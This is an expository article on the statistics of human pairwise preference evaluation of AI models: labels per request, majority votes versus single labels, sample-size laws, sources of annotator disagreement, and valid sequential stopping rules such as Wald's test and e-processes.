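Three labels per request are best and save 21%. Two to five labels cost nearly as little, so rough estimates of $b$ and $w$ are enough. A pilot with two labels per request can provide them. The estimate of $w$ is half the rate at which the two workers disagree, and the estimate of $b$ is $p(1-p)$ minus the estimate of $w$, where $p$ is the win rate.

Taking a majority vote of the three labels would remove the saving. In this example, the vote multiplies the margin by about 1.36, so the evaluator needs 54% as many requests, but each costs four units instead of two. By the planning formula, the total cost is about 8% higher than with one random worker. Voting saves money only when a new request costs more than about 1.4 times as much as a label. If all requests were alike and close to a tie, that threshold would fall to 0.6.

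Because $w/b$ equals $(1-\kappa)/\kappa$, the formula also works with published figures for agreement. The table gives the best whole number of labels to average.

| Kappa | Request costs 0.1 labels | Request costs 1 label | Request costs 10 labels | Request costs 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (the example above) | 1 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.27 (hard comparison, first run) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
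| 0.38 (hard comparison, second run) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.69 (easy comparison) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

A second label is worth buying once $r/l$ exceeds $2b/w$. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues paid two cents per label, so in their hard comparison a second label would have been worth buying only if a new pair cost more than about 1.5 cents on one day's figures, or 2.5 cents on the other's. In the easy comparison, the threshold was about nine cents. Their small generators could produce another pair of sentences for almost nothing, so single labels were the right choice.

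Other requests cost more. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* that tasks with very long inputs have made it much more expensive to generate the responses that people compare. A request can also be expensive if a specialist has to write the prompt or if both models have to work on the task for hours.

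Long outputs don't always justify repeated labels, because they also take longer to judge. Suppose a pair of stories costs ten cents to generate, and a reader paid $15 an hour needs five minutes to compare them. Each label then costs $1.25, so generating a pair for a new request costs 0.08 times as much as a label, and a second opinion on the same pair would be worthwhile only if kappa were below about 0.04. Repeated labels are easier to justify when outputs are expensive to produce but quick to judge, as with a short answer that a model reached after reading thousands of pages.

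When requests are expensive, an evaluator can also try to choose more informative ones. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a language model to predict, from the prompt and earlier comparisons, how people will judge the two models' responses. Their method favours prompts on which people will probably have a clear preference, and it weights the results so that this selection does not change the win rate it is testing. In their experiments, the full method, which also chose which models to compare, produced accurate rankings with about 7% to 22% of the total evaluation budget.

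## How difficulty changes the number of labels

In experiments by Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues, assigning one random worker per request took between 19 and about 4,500 labels to reach 0.999 confidence, depending on how close the two models were. The choice of design never changed the total by more than about fivefold. How close the models are also affects how much a majority vote raises the total compared with single labels.

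### The inverse-square law

If model A's win rate is slightly above one half, its expected lead over an even split grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of that number. The ratio of the expected lead to the random variation is therefore proportional to the win rate's margin above one half times the square root of the number of labels. If the margin halves, the evaluator needs four times as many labels to keep the same ratio.

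The same law holds for majority votes. When requests are alike and close to a tie, a majority vote of five workers multiplies the margin by about 1.9, whether the original margin is 0.02 or 0.01. Halving the workers' margin therefore halves the margin among majority answers.

A better statistical test can lower the number of labels needed, but that number still grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the margin. Lee proves this by measuring how much information each label gives for telling a small lead from a tie. For margins up to a quarter, that amount is at most 2.25 times the margin squared. If an evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real lead, Lee's bound implies that any test needs at least about 5,350 labels to confirm a margin of 0.01. The conventional test needs about 26,300, and halving the margin quadruples both numbers.

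In the simulation, the margin halved twice, from 0.1125 to 0.056 and then to 0.028. The table shows how many times more labels each design needed after each halving.

| Design | Easiest to middle | Middle to hardest | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square law | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| One random worker | 4.3 | 3.1 | 13.3 |
| Fixed worker | 4.2 | 3.1 | 13.2 |
| Two workers plus tiebreak | 4.4 | 3.3 | 14.6 |
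| Majority vote of five | 4.4 | 3.5 | 15.0 |
| Majority vote of seven | 4.2 | 3.6 | 15.4 |

In every design, the first halving of the margin multiplied the number of labels by slightly more than four, and the second by less than four. For one random worker, the planning formula predicts 273, 1,092 and 4,366 labels for the three comparisons, from easiest to hardest, and the simulation used 338, 1,440 and 4,491. The second increase looks small because the middle comparison took 32% more labels than predicted, while the hardest took only 3% more. An evaluator should still expect halving the margin to quadruple the number of labels, rather than triple it as the second halving did here.

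The likely cause, as in the easiest comparison, is that every run used the same list of requests. For the middle comparison to take 1,440 labels, the early requests on its list would have had to favour A about 13% less than intended. That difference is about two standard errors if the difficulties had a standard deviation of 0.32, which is unlucky but not extraordinary, and about six if the standard deviation was 0.1, which is practically impossible.

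This is a second sign that the paper's figure of 0.1 for the spread is a variance, as it would be in standard mathematical notation. This evidence holds only if the runs used the requests in the same order. If the program reshuffled them for each run, neither reading explains the slow runs well.

### The floor on easy comparisons

The inverse-square law stops being a good guide when one model is clearly better, because the decision rule has a minimum number of answers. A's share of the answers cannot exceed 1. Even if every answer favours A, the rule passes only when the allowance $t$ is below one half, which requires

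$$n > 2\ln(1/\delta).$$

At the three confidence levels tested on Mechanical Turk, this gives the minimums of 10, 14 and 19 requests.

Part of this floor exists because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. If two models are equal, the chance that A wins all of $n$ requests is $1/2^n$. This chance falls below 0.01 after seven requests, below 0.001 after ten and below 0.0001 after 14. An evaluator who planned an exact test in advance could therefore use about a quarter to a third fewer requests when the answers are unanimous.

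A majority vote multiplies the minimum number of labels, and in the easy comparison on Mechanical Turk it had little room to improve on a single worker. One random worker per request needed 26 labels at 0.9999 confidence, which implies that the better generator's win rate was about 0.92. A perfect vote could raise the margin over 0.5 only from 0.42 to 0.5, which would reduce the number of requests by less than a third, but a majority of five uses five times as many labels per request.

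The next table shows the planning formula's results at 0.999 confidence for requests that are all alike. Results in every row but the first are rounded up to whole requests.

| Win rate | One random worker | Majority vote of five | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 34,540 | 49,150 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 346 | 520 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 87 | 155 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 39 | 90 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 75 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 14 | 70 | 5 |

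The ratio of labels needed for a majority vote to labels needed with one worker per item is largest when labeling costs little. At a win rate of 0.9, a majority vote of five uses 53 extra labels, which would have cost about a dollar on Mechanical Turk, while at 0.51 it uses more than 14,000 extra.

The ratio also falls in the paid experiments. At 0.99 confidence, a majority of five used 50 labels in the easy comparison against 11 for one random worker, or 4.5 times as many. In the second run of the hard comparison, it used 357 labels against 187, or 1.9 times as many. This ratio is still higher than the table gives for similar win rates, because the table assumes all requests are alike.

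### Two ways for models to be close

Two models can be nearly tied either because their outputs are almost equally good on every request or because each is clearly better on about half the requests. The win rate can be the same in both cases, but a majority vote helps only in the first.

Suppose the win rate is 0.55 and the evaluator wants 0.999 confidence:

| How the requests differ | One random worker | Majority vote of five | A's share of majority answers |
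|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of workers prefer A on every request | 1,382 | 1,995 | 59.3% |
| 80% prefer A on half the requests, 30% on the other half | 1,382 | 6,250 | 55.3% |
| Everyone prefers A on 55% of requests and B on the rest | 1,382 | 6,910 | 55% |

With one random worker per request, the comparison needs the same number of labels in all three cases, because a label from a random worker on a random request favours A with probability 0.55 in each. With a majority vote, the number also depends on how the requests differ. In the last case, the five workers always agree, so four of every five labels add no information. In the middle case, voting strengthens A's wins on half the requests and B's wins on the other half, and the two effects almost cancel out.

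This explains most of the extra labels that voting needed in the simulation. The table shows how many more labels a majority of five needed than one random worker, and how many more the planning formula predicted.

| Spread of difficulties | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all requests alike) | 52% | 45% | 43% |
| Standard deviation of 0.1 | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| Standard deviation of 0.32 | 105% | 96% | 94% |
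| Simulation result | 114% | 118% | 142% |

A standard deviation of 0.32 again fits better than 0.1. The formula then comes close for the easiest comparison and reasonably close for the middle one, but it still falls well short for the hardest.

Chance could explain the rest. In the hardest comparison, the majority of five stopped after about 2,170 requests on average, while one random worker went on to about 4,490, so the two designs used different stretches of the list. If the first 2,170 requests favoured A about 12% less than intended, which is about one standard error, that would be enough to explain why voting needed so many labels. According to the formula, the number of labels voting needs relative to one worker should fall slightly as the comparison gets harder, so the rise in the simulation is probably due to chance in the list of requests.

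The Mechanical Turk results suggest that real requests also vary in difficulty. In the second run of the hard comparison, using one random worker per request took 281 labels to reach 0.999 confidence, which implies that workers favoured the better generator about 61% of the time. If all pairs had been equally difficult, a majority of five would have favoured it about 70% of the time and reached a verdict after about 86 requests, or 430 labels. It actually took about 134 requests and 668 labels, which implies that the majority favoured the better generator only 66% of the time.

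Increasing the majority from five workers to seven did not help in that run. A majority of seven needed about 136 requests, although it should have needed only 65 if the pairs had been alike. In the first run, it needed somewhat fewer requests than a majority of five, 118 compared with 134. Some of these differences may be specific to the 500 pairs, which both runs may have used.

A win rate of about 0.61 also means that the "hard" comparison on Mechanical Turk was about as difficult as the easiest one in the simulation. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues never tested paid workers on models as closely matched as those in their two harder simulations.

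### How close real models are

To see how often comparisons are this hard, Lee measured margins in existing datasets, starting with the 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena that each had at least 200 votes picking a winner. Six pairs, or 17.6%, had margins of at most 0.10. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which requires about 506 judgments by Lee's rule of 2.63 divided by the margin squared. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the share of close comparisons is wide, from about 8% to 34%.

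Most of the 34 pairs were easy to separate. Their median margin was 0.321, a win rate of about 82%, which takes only 26 judgments to detect. Lee nevertheless writes in the summary that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgments than evaluators usually collect. Lee attributes the large median to selection, because pairs with a clear winner tend to get more votes.

Today's leading models are much closer. On the usual Elo scale, a margin of 0.10 corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. In the Arena ranking that IT之家 published for the week to 22 November 2026, only 45 points separated first place from thirtieth. The first-place model would therefore win about 0.56 of its comparisons with the thirtieth, so any two of the top 30 would count as close by Lee's standard. Confirming that the first is better than the thirtieth would take about 630 judgments. The models in seventh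 to tenth place were within two points of each other, and confirming a two-point lead would take more than 300,000 judgments.

Other studies have calculated sample sizes similar to Lee's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI judges favour their own medical answers, used the same standards and calculated that it needed about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate, where Lee's rule gives 117.

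An evaluator can also use the rule in reverse to find the smallest lead that a given number of judgments can reliably detect. That lead is a win rate of about 66% with 100 judgments, 57% with 500, and 55% with 1,000. Lee recommends reporting this figure with the result, so that readers can tell whether a study could have found a difference of the size they care about.

Ties increase the number of votes needed, because the rule counts only votes that pick a winner. The median share of ties was 11.4% across the well-sampled Arena pairs, but 21.1% among the close pairs. At the close pairs' rate, getting 506 decisive judgments takes about 640 votes.

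### Images and code

Lee also found close comparisons outside chat. In Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between AI-generated images, 710 of 5,016 comparisons (14.2%) had margins of at most 0.10. In BigCodeArena, where people can run the code two models have written before they vote, 27 of 66 model pairs (41%) had margins that small. The median margin among these close comparisons was 0.045 in Pick-a-Pic and 0.049 in BigCodeArena, so a typical one would need more than 1,000 judgments.

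These shares are less reliable than the Arena figure because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes. If A's true win rate is 0.7, it will still get four, five or six of ten votes about a third of the time, making the pair look close. The image figure shows how often people are divided over two models' images for a single prompt, not how often two image models are nearly tied overall.

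Lee suggests that code is intrinsically hard to compare, since people also care about readability and design, but current rankings are more mixed. On Arena's leaderboard for building web pages and apps, as IT之家 reported it for the same week, 186 points separated first place from thirtieth. That is a win rate of about 0.74, which takes about 44 judgments to detect, compared with about 630 for the same places on the overall leaderboard. The same number of votes can therefore be ample for one kind of task and far too small for another. This does not show that code is always easier to judge, because the two leaderboards include different models and tasks.

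### What a pilot can tell

Lee advises evaluators to collect 30 to 100 decisive judgments first and use the observed margin to plan the main study. But an estimate of the win rate from 50 judgments is only accurate to within about 14 percentage points. In Lee's example, the pilot suggests a win rate of 56%. The true rate could be 70%, in which case 66 judgments would be enough, or it could be below 50%, which would mean the other model is ahead.

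A pilot is more useful for separating easy comparisons from hard ones. Among Arena pairs with at least 200 votes, the margin after the first 50 votes had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the final margin. Part of that correlation arises because the final margin includes the first 50 votes, but every pair that looked close after 50 votes was still close in the final count. An evaluator who sees a small margin in a pilot should therefore expect to need many hundreds of labels, but should not rely on the exact number the formula gives.

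### Curated and open-ended prompts

An evaluator may be able to increase the margin by choosing different prompts. Lee compared Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, with MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set, and concluded that curated prompts produce larger margins, but the evidence is mixed. With 50 judgments per pair, the typical lead was 6.6 standard errors on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Arena. But among the pairs for which Lee reports margins, MT-Bench had a slightly smaller median margin (0.285 versus 0.321) and a slightly higher share of close pairs (three of 15 versus six of 34).

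Lee attributes MT-Bench's advantage to its lower variation between prompts. Arena's variation was about 1.5 times as large, but the comparison is unfair because almost every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair of models. With one vote, a prompt's win rate can only be 0 or 1, so disagreement between people looks like a difference between prompts. MT-Bench had several votes per prompt, so Lee could separate the two. Adding both kinds of variation together reduces the ratio to about 1.3.

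Even if the prompts really differed less from each other, that would not by itself reduce the number of labels needed with one random worker per request. That number depends only on the win rate, as in the example with a win rate of 0.55. Curated prompts help if they make the better model win more often, for instance by testing skills in which the models differ. The result then applies to those prompts, and the better model's lead may be smaller on ordinary users' requests.

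Lee also tested whether an evaluator could find the most informative types of prompt during the study. The method uses some of the labels on every type, then the rest on the types with the largest margins. Lee proves that no such strategy can do much better than sampling all types in proportion when the difference between the models could be in any type. In replays of existing votes, the method did not help on Arena, but on MT-Bench it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few pairs of models.

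## Which quantity the comparison measures

Comparing labeling designs by the number of labels they need makes sense only if they all lead to the same winner. Single labels and majority votes can lead to different winners, and in that case collecting more labels only makes the evaluator more confident in the winner under the chosen design.

### One set of requests, two winners

On any request, some share of all workers would prefer model A's output. An evaluator who asks one random worker per request estimates the average of these shares, which is the win rate. If the evaluator instead took a majority vote among a very large number of workers, every share above one half would count as a full win for A. The evaluator would then be estimating the *majority share*, which is the share of requests on which most workers prefer A.

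Suppose there are 100 requests. On 65 of them, 70% of workers prefer A, and on the other 35 only 5% do. The win rate is

$$0.65 \times 0.70 + 0.35 \times 0.05 = 0.4725,$$

so B is ahead. But most workers prefer A on 65 of the 100 requests, so the majority share puts A far ahead.

Majority votes among a few workers give results in between. Three workers produce a majority for A with probability 0.784 if 70% of all workers prefer A, and with probability 0.007 if 5% do. A therefore wins 51.2% of these majority votes. The table also shows how many labels the planning formula requires at 0.999 confidence, if new requests arrive in the same proportions.

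| Workers per request | A's share of final answers | Winner | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3% | B | 4,570 |
| 3 | 51.2% | A | 70,300 |
| 5 | 54.4% | A | 8,760 |
| 7 | 56.8% | A | 5,210 |

With about 5,000 labels, an evaluator could confidently choose B using one worker per request, or A using votes of seven. Votes of three are the worst choice here because the two models score almost the same, so a verdict takes about 15 times as many labels as with one worker per request.

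District elections can produce the same conflict. A party that wins many districts narrowly and loses the rest badly can take most of the seats with a minority of the votes.

The conflict comes from how the evaluator counts the labels. Averaging the five labels for each request again estimates the win rate, and an evaluator who keeps all five can calculate both results.

The two quantities can favour different models only if preferences are skewed across requests. The win rate depends on the average request, while the majority share is above one half only if A is ahead on the median request. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues drew the difficulties in their simulation from a normal distribution, which has the same average and median, so the two quantities could not favour different models. In their hard comparison on Mechanical Turk, single labels and majority votes favoured the same generator,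 but one pair of generators is little evidence of how often the methods conflict.

The choice can also affect a significance test. *WavAlign* (2026), a study of spoken-dialogue models, took the majority vote on each item and recorded a tie if no option had a strict majority. It then dropped the ties and ran a sign test, which gives the probability that equally good models would produce a split of wins and losses at least as uneven as the one observed. If very large panels judged the 100 requests in the example, A would win 65 and lose 35. The sign test would give a p-value of about 0.0035 in A's favour, even though about 53% of workers' choices would go to B.

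### Which winner a developer should want

A developer who has to offer one model to everyone has good reason to use the win rate. If 100 people each send one of the requests in the example, about 53 will prefer B's answer. The majority share does not count the 30% of workers who prefer B on the requests that A wins, who represent users who would have been happier with B. This argument assumes that the workers have tastes similar to the users' and that the requests are typical of what users ask.

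The best argument for the majority share applies when each request has a right answer. Perhaps A is correct on the 65 requests, but B's mistakes there are subtle and 30% of workers miss them. On the other 35, A's mistakes are obvious and 95% of workers notice them. A is then better on 65% of requests, but single labels lead to the wrong verdict however many the evaluator collects. Dorner and Hardt's theorem in favour of single labels does not cover this case, because it assumes that workers are at least as accurate on requests where the better model is right as on requests where the worse model is right.

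The win rate therefore suits questions of taste, and the majority share suits questions of fact that most workers get right. Many evaluations mix taste and fact. When Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues asked which sentence was more natural, a worker who disagreed with the majority may have missed a grammatical error or simply speak differently.

The win rate is also closer to what developers already use in training. The standard way to learn from preference labels is to give each answer a score, so that answers with higher scores are more likely to win. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that if people differ in ways the data do not record, these scores rank answers by *Borda count*, which is how often a randomly chosen person would prefer an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Training on majority labels instead would give narrow and overwhelming majorities the same weight.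 Neither method measures how strongly each person prefers an answer.

The win rate also needs no rule for split votes. If two workers disagree, each model gets half a win. In MultiPref, where the two experts disagreed on about half the items, the majority label often depended on an arbitrary rule. *Whose Gold?* reports that the agreement between rankings fell to 0.467, where 1 means the same order, when the rule favoured the first answer over a tie and a tie over the second answer. The opposite rule did not have this effect. *Whose Gold?* attributes the difference to the labels, which favoured the second answer by 1.78 to 1.

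### Three explanations for a 70–30 split

Whether the 30% should count depends on why they disagree, and ordinary labels do not show the reason. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference on a request, even with unlimited labels. Their model allows at least three explanations for a request on which A gets 70% of the labels:

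| What the workers are like | Two different workers disagree | The same worker disagrees when asked twice | Workers with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A and 60% guess | 42% | 30% | 60% |

If each person's answer varies in the same way when the question is repeated, the disagreement is noise. If people hold firm but different views, a developer might give them different answers. If most people are guessing, the outputs may be equally good or the question may be unclear. Asking more people once each can't tell these cases apart, because two different workers disagree equally often in all three.

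Asking the same person twice does help. Code a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, and let $V$ be the variance between workers' long-run averages. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{V}{2},$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the probability that two workers disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the probability that one worker gives two different answers. With 70% firmly for A and 30% firmly for B, $V$ is 0.84 and the gap is 0.42, as in the table. Repeats measure lasting disagreement, but the evaluator also has to offer a "no preference" option to find out how many people are guessing.

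The formula assumes that a worker's memory of the first answer does not affect the second. If people repeat what they said before, random choices will look like stable preferences. The ten participants who repeated comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so after three days and could not see their earlier choices. Judgements of "slightly better" were still unstable, so the researchers tested models only on comparisons that people had called "much better".

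Saravanan and colleagues also simulated requests that had the same average preferences but different causes of disagreement. A program had to decide whether to treat the disagreement as noise, personalise the answer or ask for more information. It did little better than chance with ordinary labels alone, and chose reliably only when it also had both repeated questions and a "no preference" option. The simulation used 512 ordinary labels per request, which is far too expensive for most evaluations. But an evaluator who only wants to know how much of the disagreement is lasting *on average* can repeat one question on each of several hundred requests and pool the results.

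In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories. They found that most disagreements came from factors such as unclear tasks or differences in response style, and they reject the common assumption that disagreement is simple noise.

Some of it is noise, however, which an evaluator cannot remove just by dismissing a few bad workers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the variation in each person's ratings within a theme with a random baseline for that person. In PluriHarms, one of the study's datasets, ratings were usually more consistent than the baseline. But people's consistency varied by degree, with no clear line between reliable and unreliable annotators.

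### Twenty-five opinions on each pair

An evaluator should keep disagreement between annotators if it carries information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that researchers should publish each annotator's preferences instead of one combined label. It warns that training on combined labels gives a model the same reward for a decisive choice whether people agreed or were divided. It cites the HelpSteer2 dataset, which first provided only the average scores of five annotators and later added their individual ratings.

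Most datasets have too few labels per pair to show how divided people are. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 labels on each of 500 pairs of AI responses. The pairs came from 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a two-sentence advertisement for a mobile car-cleaning service. Workers could call either response much better or slightly better, or say the two were similar.

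Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by *entropy*, which is zero if everyone chooses the same option and highest if all options are equally popular. Entropy was towards the high end for most pairs. On some pairs, workers split almost evenly over all five options, so a majority label would have hidden most of the workers' answers.

These results exaggerate how often people disagree about which response is better. If 13 workers call a response much better and 12 call it slightly better, they all prefer the same response, yet the entropy of their ratings is 43% of its maximum. The researchers also chose prompts with many good answers and grouped similar responses so that they could select ones that differed from each other. People would probably disagree less about responses to ordinary requests with a right answer. Because the responses came from many models, the data cannot show whether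 single labels and majority votes would favour different models in a direct comparison.

AI judges also matched people's average preferences less well on the pairs people disagreed about most. Part of this drop is expected, because the average preference is close to zero when people are almost evenly split. Much of the remaining variation between these pairs is then chance, even with 25 labels.

Even a majority vote of 25 workers can pick the output that most people don't prefer. If 60% of all workers prefer A on a request, a majority of 25 will favour B about 15% of the time. If 55% prefer A, the majority will favour B about 31% of the time. Estimating the majority share accurately therefore takes many labels when many requests are close, whereas the win rate can be estimated without knowing which output most workers prefer on any single request.

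Keeping only the winner can also make options look less equal than they are. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) compared three candidate responses across a set of prompts. At least two thirds of people accepted the first candidate on 79 prompts, the second on 80 and the third on 73. Picking a single winner for each prompt discarded 30%, 55% and 80% of those cases, leaving about 55, 36 and 15. The first candidate then seemed clearly dominant, although people had accepted the second just as often.

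### Why some studies recommend many responses

Several studies recommend many responses per item because they measure how well a model reproduces human disagreement. In the simulations by Pandita and colleagues, accuracy compares only the model's most common answer with the raters' most common answer. *Total variation* measures the distance between their full distributions of answers. If 70% of people call a comment toxic and a model does so 60% of the time, the total variation is 0.10.

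For each score, the researchers looked for the smallest total number of responses that could show a significant difference between the two simulated models. They used five sets of ratings, including safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations and offensiveness ratings by people in 21 countries. The table gives these totals, with the best number of responses per item in brackets.

| Ratings | Answer options | Accuracy | Total variation |
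|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 3 | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness | 2 | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, point of view | 5 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, job changes | 12 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

The only set where accuracy needed many responses per item had 12 answer options, and further simulations suggest that the number of options matters. In artificial data where some answers were more common than others, the best number of responses per item for accuracy was 1 for two options, 2 for three, 4 for four, 10 for five and 80 for twelve. A forced choice between two outputs has only two options, which favours single labels.

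The small budgets for total variation are less useful than they look because they cover so few items. At 120 responses per item, 1,000 responses cover only eight comments, and at 240 per item, 250 responses cover a single tweet. That can be enough in a simulation that adds the same kind of noise to every item, but real models are better at some topics than others, and eight comments are too few to show this. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other kinds of noise or collect new data to check their results.

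Even for total variation, the benefit of collecting many responses per item can be small. With a total of 2,500 responses on toxic comments, the better model had the better score in 86% of runs with one response per item, 77% with 25 and 87% with 250. With one response per item, total variation only measures whether two answers match, so it gives the same result as accuracy. But with 250 per item, the better model had the higher accuracy in only 23% of runs. Ties probably explain part of this, because 2,500 responses then cover only ten comments.

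*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* found that even with 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to detect a significant difference in average distance from the human ratings. In some cases it favours up to 100 responses per item. It treated responses to different items as independent, but *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* found that tracking raters across items can raise the required budget.

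Measuring a distance takes many responses per item because random errors do not cancel out across items. Suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic, and a perfect model gives that answer 70% of the time. If the evaluator compares one human response with one model response, the two will differ 42% of the time, so the perfect model will look badly wrong. With 100 responses from each, the shares of "toxic" answers will typically differ by only about five percentage points. Checking more comments with one response each would not remove the error. Because distances are never negative, a mismatch on one comment cannot offset a mismatch on another.

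Errors cancel out when an evaluator estimates a win rate. A worker who prefers B on a request where most people prefer A lowers A's count by one, and a worker who disagrees with the majority on another request may raise it by one. Each label is an unbiased estimate of the share of workers who prefer A on that request, so the average over many requests approaches the win rate even if each pair gets only one label. The studies that recommend many responses therefore do not contradict the case for single labels.

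Korn and Welty compare the choice to judging a restaurant. An evaluator can ask 1,000 people to try one meal each, or ask 20 people to try the same 50 meals. The first gives a better idea of whether diners like the restaurant overall, while the second shows which dishes people disagree about.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* also explains how to adapt its method to models that write long answers. The evaluator would drop the human reference answers, simulate the ratings people give to each model's output, and compare those ratings using a new score. The researchers did not test this version, so their figure of 100 responses per item does not carry over to workers choosing between two outputs.

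## When label collection may stop

The number of labels a comparison needs depends on the win rate, which nobody knows in advance. An evaluator can avoid guessing it by checking the result as labels arrive and stopping once the lead is large enough. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues did this, but the Hoeffding rule they used is valid for only one check at a preset sample size, so it does not guarantee their stated confidence of 0.999.

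### Many chances to be wrong

Suppose two models are equally good and the error tolerance is 0.001. If the evaluator checks once, after 1,000 answers, the rule names a winner about 0.02% of the time. That is well within the 0.2% that the bound allows for two equal models. If the evaluator checks after every answer, a lucky streak at any point ends the evaluation, and later answers cannot correct it. A standard approximation for random walks gives these rough chances of a false winner:

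| Answers collected, with a check after each | Chance of a false winner |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 15,000 | 0.8% |

The chance passes 0.2% after about 200 answers and keeps growing. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) describe the same problem in *Always Valid Inference* for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page on live visitors. An experimenter who keeps testing until a result is significant will eventually find a difference between identical versions. With 10,000 observations, the error rate can be more than twice the stated rate. The Hoeffding rule's error rate grows slowly because the rule is much stricter than an ordinary significance test.

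The risk of choosing the weaker model is greatest when the two models are nearly tied. In the hardest comparison that Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues simulated, with a win rate of about 0.53, the same approximation puts this risk at only about 0.02%. It exceeds 0.1% only when the win rate is between about 0.49 and 0.51. Their verdicts were therefore probably right, but the rule is unsafe for models as close as the leaders on Arena.

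### What a valid rule does to the counts

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the simplest fix. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of answers $T$ in advance and replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the allowance with $\ln(T/\delta)$. Each of the $T$ possible checks then has at most a $\delta/T$ chance of error, so the total chance of error is at most $\delta$.

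With a win rate of 0.6125 and a maximum of 3,500 answers, the repair raises the planned number of labels from 273 to about 595. *PRoA* (2022), a method for testing robustness, uses a bound that requires no maximum sample size. The bound's allowance contains a term that grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size.

A stricter rule raises the counts for every design, so it hardly changes their order. With a maximum of 500 answers, the minimum number of unanimous answers needed to stop at 0.999 confidence rises from 14 to 27. In the easy comparison on Mechanical Turk, a majority of five would need 135 labels instead of 70, and one random worker about 36 instead of 19. The stricter rule slightly favors majority votes because they produce fewer answers to check. A budget of 10,000 labels allows 10,000 checks with single labels but only 2,000 with votes of five, which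 makes the repaired allowance equivalent to about 10% fewer requests.

The supply of pairs matters more. In the second run of the hard comparison, using one random worker per pair would have required about 530 pairs under the repaired rule, but only 500 were available, so single labels would often have failed to produce a verdict. A majority of five would have required only about 250 pairs, though about 1,270 labels.

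### From Wald's test to a running product

A better remedy is a test designed for repeated checking, like the sequential test Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control in factories. It compares two possibilities, such as a win rate of 0.6 for model A and a win rate of 0.5. After each label, the evaluator calculates how many times more probable all the labels so far would be under the first possibility than under the second. A label for A multiplies this ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a label for B multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

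The evaluator declares A better if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, and accepts that the win rate is 0.5 if the ratio falls to a lower threshold. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, when one of the two possibilities is true, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

An *e-process* extends this idea to cases where the evaluator does not know the size of the lead. Code a label $y$ as 1 if the worker prefers A and 0 if the worker prefers B. The process starts at $E_0 = 1$, and each label updates it:

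$$E_n = E_{n-1} \times \left(1 + \lambda\left(y_n - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right).$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 2, is the size of the bet on A. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8, as in Wald's test. The evaluator may change $\lambda$ from label to label, but must choose it before seeing the next label. The evaluator declares A the winner once $E_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error tolerance.

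The guarantee holds no matter when the evaluator stops. If A's win rate $p$ is at most one half, the average factor is $1 + \lambda(p - 1/2)$, which is at most 1. The process is then like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game, and no rule for when to stop can raise its average above the starting value of 1.

Suppose the evaluator stops as soon as the process reaches $1/\alpha$. If this happened in more than a share $\alpha$ of evaluations, those evaluations alone would bring the average above $\alpha \times 1/\alpha = 1$, because the process is never negative. The chance that it *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha$. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

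### Eleven labels by hand

At α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. With a large bet of $\lambda = 1$, each label for A multiplies the process by 1.5, and each label for B halves it.

| Label | Worker prefers | Process after the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.50 |
| 2 | A | 2.25 |
| 3 | B | 1.13 |
| 4 | A | 1.69 |
| 5 | A | 2.53 |
| 6 | A | 3.80 |
| 7 | A | 5.70 |
| 8 | A | 8.54 |
| 9 | A | 12.81 |
| 10 | A | 19.22 |
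| 11 | A | 28.83 |

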